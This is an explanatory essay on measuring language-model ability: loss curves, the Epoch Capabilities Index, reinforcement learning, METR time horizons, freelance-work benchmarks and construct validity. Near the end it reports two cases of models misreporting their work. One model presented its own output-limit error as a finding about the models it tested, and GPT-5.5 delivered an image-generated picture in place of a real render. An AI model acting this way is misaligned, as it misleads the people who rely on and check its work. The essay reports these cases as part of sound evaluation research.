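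Newer models may have an advantage of this kind on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* describes a criticism, linking to Ord, that recent models are trained with more focus on code. If so, their loss would fall faster on code than on other text, and the curve would exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov measured other developers' models on web text, code and miscellaneous text and found that the three losses correlate strongly. This weakens the criticism, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's models would do on other text.

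Earlier work also gives reason for caution about using a single source of text. Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 585 kinds of text, from the New York Times to a Reddit forum on depression. They built it because researchers usually report one figure, even though a model's perplexity on one kind of text may not carry over to others.

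The tokenizer is another source of error. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports some concern that the curve doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, with a loss of 0.91 each, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits it into 950 tokens (an invented figure) and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.96.

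Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If OpenAI didn't make such a correction, GPT-4o and its successors improved more than the curve shows, and part of the flat stretch is an artefact. The missing correction wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

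### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, it runs from the first Claude model to unreleased ones. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

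Both posts were part of a debate about how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan would instead combine a score for finished models with tests of whether the models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

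Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model judges the results, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers measure the loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains there. A limit on loss could also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

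### The same loss with very different scores

Kaplan's strongest evidence compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group, created the index to combine scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values so that they fit the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

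where σ is the sigmoid. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that took different tests are comparable as long as enough other models link the tests together.

A steady climb in the index can produce a steep rise on a single benchmark. If α is 0.2 (an invented figure), a model scores 12% when it is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty and 88% when it is 10 points above. But the index has no natural unit. As with IQ, the statistical model determines what counts as an equal step, so 10 points at the bottom of the scale may not be the same amount of ability as 10 points at the top.

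Faisal gives the figures from Kaplan's post, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. With the slope from the example above, a 22-point gain would raise a benchmark score from 10% to 90%. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise by less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

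Loss still matters when comparing the two models that had not learned to reason at length. GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four models, scores 10 points more than GPT-4o. A better base model therefore did help, but less than reasoning did.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Ivanov's extreme example of why there can't be an upper bound is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. The lower bound can fail if a company does the post-training badly.

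Loss also doesn't measure what happens when people use the model. o3 can spend thousands of tokens on a problem before it answers, and an agent can run programs, read the error messages and try again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Raschka still finds it fascinating how well loss correlates with the performance people perceive. The correlation is plausible over several years, because everything improved in that time, but it doesn't hold among models with the same pretraining.

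### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons other than loss. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public, so that anyone can measure their loss. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

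ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the improvement per year among models whose base models had the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35 to 75%).

The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, and the choice of text made little difference. But with only 19 models, the regression has trouble separating the effect of loss from that of release date, particularly because newer models also tend to have lower losses. Release date also stands for everything that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, and closer attention to the kinds of problems in benchmarks.

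Ivanov acknowledges that the result may not apply to the largest companies. At OpenAI, the share of progress that came with lower loss seems to have varied a great deal. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost all of the progress came with little change in loss, while in 2026 loss and ability improved together.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it already knows, low loss may still be what determines which abilities a model can have. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning the same problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and let each model try many times. The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem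 with probability q on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given many attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. A base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

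Critics replied that many attempts give a model many chances to be right by accident. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would get the right answer at least once 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, which they checked with another model. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases, so accidents don't explain all of their result.

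A second reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can take a small model beyond what repeated sampling can get from its base model.

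On long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. If a base model gets each step right 80% of the time, its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake is about 2 in 10 billion. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The ability was arguably latent in the base model, since every step was already likely to be right, but nobody could have got the finished work out of it. If the one-line definition is applied to training instead of scale, the ability counts as absent before training and present after it.

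Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This would fit the idea that reinforcement learning improves the kinds of work it trains on more than general ability, although one test is weak evidence.

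Reinforcement learning often works by making a model's rare successes common, and it can sometimes enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most of the controlled comparisons use small models and short problems, and they provide little evidence about how much each effect contributes to training at the largest companies.

### Sudden over time or sudden with scale

The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic plot loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be more useful for studying emergence because abilities can improve suddenly over time even when they improve steadily with scale. Suppose models gain 10 points on an index for every tenfold increase in compute. If a company triples its compute every year, its models gain 4.8 points a year. If it then switches to a ninefold increase every year, they gain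 9.5 points a year, and the graph of scores against time bends sharply upward.

Conversely, an ability that appears over a narrow range of scale would look gradual over time if companies moved through that range slowly. Models can also improve over time with little increase in scale. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had estimated. Better training methods had contributed more than those estimates allowed for.

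The rate at which ECI scores rise has changed over time in a way that could cause this confusion. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a pseudonymous writer compared each company's record. The best score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but this was almost entirely due to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they also had a single speedup of about two times.

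The timing matters because people attribute the first break to reasoning models and the second to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks why the second isn't just the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, though one might expect it to be if progress had sped up twice for separate reasons.

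METR had reached a different view in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain, but cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether it would answer nostalgebraist's question. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

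Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see what other shapes would fit. dprkay suspects that there was a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and a moderate acceleration afterwards. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but not against this combination. If dprkay is right, part of what looks like faster progress over time is an effect of scale, because the larger models were introduced at a particular date. The graph has too few models to establish whether this explanation is correct.

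Later data could help distinguish some of these explanations. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier discussion of how long a task AI models can complete, suggests that progress sped up because companies were rapidly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining. Once the two are equal, this source of extra speed ends, and its total effect is to bring later progress forward by less than a year. If this explains Anthropic's break, the curve should return to a slower rate, whereas there is no obvious reason for it to slow down if the cause is AI assistance with research.

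People who use the models also report sudden changes. The programmer Simon Willison counts three in a year. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) dates the first to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but Willison had needed to correct it too often for it to save time. With Opus 4.5, it got most everyday coding problems right. The second change came with Anthropic's Fable models in June and July 2026. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes another in October, this time in creating computer games by telling a model what to build. Claude Opus 5.5 had improved at several skills this requires, such as 3D modelling.

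These are one experienced user's judgements. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". A gradual gain in reliability can change how people work within weeks, because an agent goes from a nuisance to a tool for daily work when it needs correcting on one job in twenty instead of one in three. GPT-5.1 also came out during the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve, so OpenAI's coding agent crossed the line that month without a large improvement in predicting code.

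## Should a model be judged by what it can generate?

People use language models for the code they write and the problems they solve, and GPT-4o and o3 are far apart in this although they predict text about equally well. It is tempting to draw a general lesson from such cases and from the reports of emergent abilities. In steps, the argument is:

1. People value a language model for what it produces.
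2. As models grew, they gained abilities that neither their loss nor the tests designed for earlier models had revealed.
3. Loss and those older tests therefore miss part of what makes a model valuable.
4. So people should judge a model by its generative capacity, which is the range and quality of correct, usable output it can produce itself.

The view that a model should be judged by what it can generate is a reconstruction from claims that different writers make separately. *Emergent Abilities as Evidence for the Efficacy of Scaled Training*, a 1Cademy course note, treats new abilities as compelling evidence for training at scale, but that conclusion is about how to build models, not how to rank them. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky used "generative capacity" in a different sense, for the range of sentences and structures that a grammar can define.

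### A strong version and a weak one

The second step has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, abilities appear in real jumps, which a smoothly falling loss can't show. In the weak version, abilities may improve smoothly, but the loss still doesn't show which tasks a model can do, or when it does them reliably enough to be useful.

Each jump that turns out to be an artefact of scoring, or of training only one model of each size, weakens the case for the strong version. Real jumps don't fully support it either. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, the clearest case so far, the jump also appeared in the loss on held-out text. And much of the evidence for jumps comes from tests on which models don't write their own answers. More than a third of the entries in Wei's catalogue are multiple-choice subjects from MMLU. Jumps on these tests are a reason to give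 models exams, but not to prefer written answers to multiple-choice ones.

The weak version doesn't depend on jumps. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued for something close to it in 2021, in an online debate about whether GPT-3 had broken with earlier trends. Another participant had plotted results in bits per character, a version of the loss, on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text that researchers used to compare language models. The plot put GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern answered that there is "nothing obvious" about a score of 0.80 that makes a model useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. A forecaster could extend the line to predict how low the score would go, but not at what score a model could break into computers, or how much money another 0.01 would be worth.

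The other participant replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. When Google tested a chatbot, human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. This is good evidence that perplexity is related to the quality of output, but Google could find the relationship only by collecting the ratings.

Someone could take the reply further and argue that a smooth curve makes loss sufficient. Suppose that every task has a function f such that

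score on the task = f(loss)

and that the score never falls as the loss improves. Then a model with a lower loss does at least as well on every task, and ranking models by loss gives the right order. Du and colleagues' models, which trained on the same text, came close to this.

However, each task has its own f, and researchers can find it only by having models do the task. Suppose that scores on one task start to rise once the loss falls to 2.5, and scores on another once it falls to 2.0 (invented figures). A model with a loss of 2.2 can do some of the first task and none of the second, but nobody could work that out from its loss alone. The function also changes with the training text and with post-training, as GPT-4o and o3 show. The smoother metric that Schaeffer and colleagues used for sums still tested the models' output but marked it less strictly; it did not measure the loss on general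 text.

The weak version therefore holds, but it supports less than step 4 claims. It shows that people need to test a model on the tasks they care about, but not whether those tests should have the model choose an answer, write one, or produce a whole piece of work.

### From perplexity to finished work

Researchers gradually began to test what models generate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the older practice in machine learning, which was to train a model on one part of a dataset and report how accurately it predicted the rest. The first scaling laws follow this practice because they predict models' error on the same kind of text they were trained on.

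GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, shifted attention to nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is positive. The model returned a label or a score on every task. Developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of their model for each one. BERT did very well, although it wasn't designed to write a paragraph. In 2019 the best systems passed GLUE's human baseline, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out that year.

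With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the best fine-tuned system, which had far fewer parameters, scored 89.0. Yet when OpenAI asked people whether a human or GPT-3 had written short news articles, people were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Earlier researchers had recast varied tasks, such as summarizing a text and judging its sentiment, as questions that a model answers in words. GPT-3 could attempt nearly all such tasks without a separate fine-tuned copy for each, and a SuperGLUE score doesn't reflect that.

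Researchers then usually tested models by having them answer short questions in writing or write programs that a computer could run and check. Once models could use a web browser, run software and save files, they began to be given whole jobs.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests survived because a computer can mark them instantly and the marking leaves little room for dispute. But the options help a model even when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. Without options, it scores 40%. With four options, it can also guess about a quarter of the other 60 correctly, which raises its score to about 55%. If it can rule out two wrong options on each of those 60, it scores about 70%.

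A more serious flaw in multiple-choice tests is that models can often pick the right option on popular benchmarks without seeing the question, as Chandak and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They propose answer matching instead, in which a model answers the question without seeing the options and a second model checks whether the response matches a reference answer.

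The researchers compared the methods with human grades of written answers to two difficult benchmarks. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, even when a small model did the matching. Multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with the human grades, as did grades from a model that had no reference answer. Several models' rankings also changed when they had to write their answers.

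A choice test can be very misleading. *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an earlier study from Taiwan in which an AI system scored nearly as well as people on such a test. The system was relying on words such as "not" and their position in the sentence, and its performance collapsed when the researchers removed these clues.

This is better evidence for step 4 than any evidence about emergence, and it would be just as good if every ability improved smoothly. Multiple-choice scores are also harder to forecast, because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. However, the evidence concerns short answers that a grader can check against a known correct answer. When the task is to choose, as in sorting spam from other email, a multiple-choice test is the natural test.

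### Doing a freelancer's job

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) requires much more than short answers. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released it in October 2025 because most research benchmarks test isolated skills and so give little idea of how much work AI could take over, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total.

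The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

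At the launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the center tested less than eight months later. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These rates correspond to 6, 38 and 99 of 240 projects.

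Part of the apparent speedup in progress, from 13 percentage points in about eight months to more than 25 in about four, comes from the shape of an S-curve. On the scale ln(p/(1 − p)), where a sigmoid becomes a straight line, the gains are about 2.0 and 1.3, or roughly 0.25 and 0.33 a month. A fairly steady underlying improvement could therefore account for most of the speedup. Whether the underlying curve was smooth matters little to a client, because agents that could do 6 of these projects can now do 99.

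Some of the gain also comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham write that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because Fable 5 costs more per token. Extra time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only about 4%.

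### Turning passes and failures into hours

An automation rate depends on which projects are in the test, so 41% has no meaning apart from those 240. METR's time horizon relates a model's successes to something outside the test, the time that people need for the same tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take on each task, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR uses a sigmoid for the second step:

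chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and β sets the steepness. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Each attempt either passes or fails, as with exact match. But the tasks take humans from a few seconds to many hours, so a slightly better model passes a few more tasks near its limit, and h rises slightly. METR therefore gets a continuous measure without giving partial credit for any answer.

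As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady growth in the time horizon can mean a steep rise in success on a single task. If β is 0.7 (an invented figure), the success rate on an eight-hour task rises from 11% to 89% as the horizon grows from one hour to 64 hours. That takes less than two years if horizons double every 3.6 months.

METR's researchers now estimate that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models' horizons at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. METR needed longer tasks to keep up with the models because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

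Many jobs need a success rate above 50%. With β at 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours could complete tasks of about 7 hours 80% of the time. A time horizon comes closer than a loss figure to what the weak version requires, because it includes both how long the tasks are and how often the model succeeds.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are much less certain. If the recorded times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28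 to 47%. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task they can do.

The method also relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This holds for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the RLI, where success rates didn't fall as human time rose. Models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A horizon of 27 hours applies to mostly software-related tasks, so someone hiring an architect or a composer can't infer much from it.

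Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon overstates what models can do in practice. Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations from general capability scores, so they may contain errors that METR's direct measurements don't. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless tidy test tasks really do differ from everyday research.

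Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, which developers find hard to train with reinforcement learning because no program can check the result.

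### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, it proposed taking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. For a larger version, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. They graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task.

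In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index of general capability. Even an index built from many test scores can therefore miss a large difference on one employer's work, and a loss figure would hardly be a better guide.

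Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean models are two thirds of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. As with exact match, the probabilities also multiply. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, Epoch could use its work unchanged only about 1% of the time. If the model met each one 82% of the time, that would rise to 14%.

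Partial credit can hide errors that mislead readers. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other requirements the report met. Fable 5.1 did meet the standard on one task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test because the model usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this work.

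### Leaked answers, tools and graders

Tests of finished work, like any test, can leak into a model's training data. Some of the original RLI deliverables are on the public web. The organizers block the pages they know of, but Brand and Burnham note that other sites may hold copies. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, about 5% of tasks assume a date that has already passed, so a model may look up events it should be predicting. Still, a 3D model is harder to reproduce from memory than the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and the RLI's organizers have published only 10 of its 240 projects. Leaks affect loss too, making it too low on text the model has already trained on.

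A more serious objection is that a test of finished work measures a model together with its software, instructions and budget. On the RLI, some agents had to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD because Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the test's operating system. Brand and Burnham suspect a similar problem with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks that gave models 79 special tools. Many of these only repackaged programming libraries that the models could probably have used better directly.

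A failure therefore shows only that the model failed with one set-up, and it might succeed with another. Scores on finished work are best read as a lower bound on what a model can do. Loss doesn't have this problem, but only because nobody measures it under the conditions in which people use the finished product.

Grading is slow and expensive when people do it, and the obvious remedy is to have a model do it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. Its designers adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier agents, then applied it to two new models:

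| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly exaggerated the progress. A proper check requires opening the project in professional software and inspecting it, which models are bad at. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice. Answer matching has less of this problem because comparing a short answer with a reference is much easier than inspecting a project file.

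Human graders are imperfect too. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether they judge work as a paying client would or by its superficial qualities. But for now human judgement is the better guide to how much a model can do, though an automated judge can show which of two models is ahead.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

In psychology, a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this concept to AI. A mathematics benchmark is meant to show whether a model can do mathematics, but the score may be a poor guide, since rewording a question or changing the names in it can shift results drastically. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Communications of the ACM the well-known example of models that can pass a bar exam but "would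 fail at practicing law".

Testing finished work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but only 2.5% of RLI projects. Both scores are correct for the particular work each benchmark covers, though the benchmarks' names suggest they measure economically valuable work in general. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take people about seven hours, while RLI projects are mostly multimedia and take four times as long.

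Both benchmarks also give the agent one complete set of instructions and grade a single submission. Real jobs involve questions, changes of plan and knowledge of the company, which the benchmarks leave out. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that whole professions are automated.

Researchers can get closer to a model's underlying ability by combining many tests. But a single general factor extracted from a large set of benchmark scores tends to reflect little more than the model's size. The thesis on construct validity therefore separates the effect of size from specific abilities, and its method predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues. This gives some support to the weak version, because a model's size, like its loss, leaves out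 differences that matter for particular tasks.

### Output without understanding

A person who can write a good short story can usually recognize one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) found that this doesn't hold for AI models. It compared how well models generated text and images with how well they chose among given answers and answered questions about their own output. The models often did better than people at generating but worse on the tests of understanding. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. But the mismatch hasn't disappeared, since Hong found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

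In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

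The researchers conclude that correct answers to a few good exam questions are much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. A few questions are enough to test a person because people who answer them correctly rarely misunderstand the concept in some other way, but models can make mistakes that no person would make.

Some scientists reply, according to Communications of the ACM, that a right answer is a right answer however the system got it. This is convincing for a finished project that a client inspects. It is less so when a model has to handle cases that nobody will check, because success on the tested cases is then useful only if it carries over to the unchecked ones. The evidence on Potemkin understanding doesn't favour prediction over output either, because the researchers found the failures by asking for several kinds of output about the same concept, such as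 a definition and a poem. Their result is a reason to test the same ability in more than one way, and to test judging as well as producing when a job requires both.

### Qualities that a capacity score leaves out

Generative capacity refers to the best work a model can produce, but a model with a great deal of it can still give bad advice. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other gives confident wrong answers. Both score 60%, but the first is much safer to rely on.

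The second model lacks calibration, which means that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Loss is higher for confident mistakes than for uncertain ones, while pass-or-fail scoring treats them as equal. If a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer and gives the correct one of four options a probability of 1%, its loss on that answer is 4.6. If it had spread its probability evenly, the loss would be 1.39. A low loss still doesn't guarantee that a finished assistant will express uncertainty accurately, because post-training can change how it answers, so calibration needs a separate test.

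Honesty also needs its own measure. The RLI counts GPT-5.5's substitute picture as one failed project. The result would have been the same if GPT-5.5 had delivered the crude 3D model with a note saying it couldn't produce the render.
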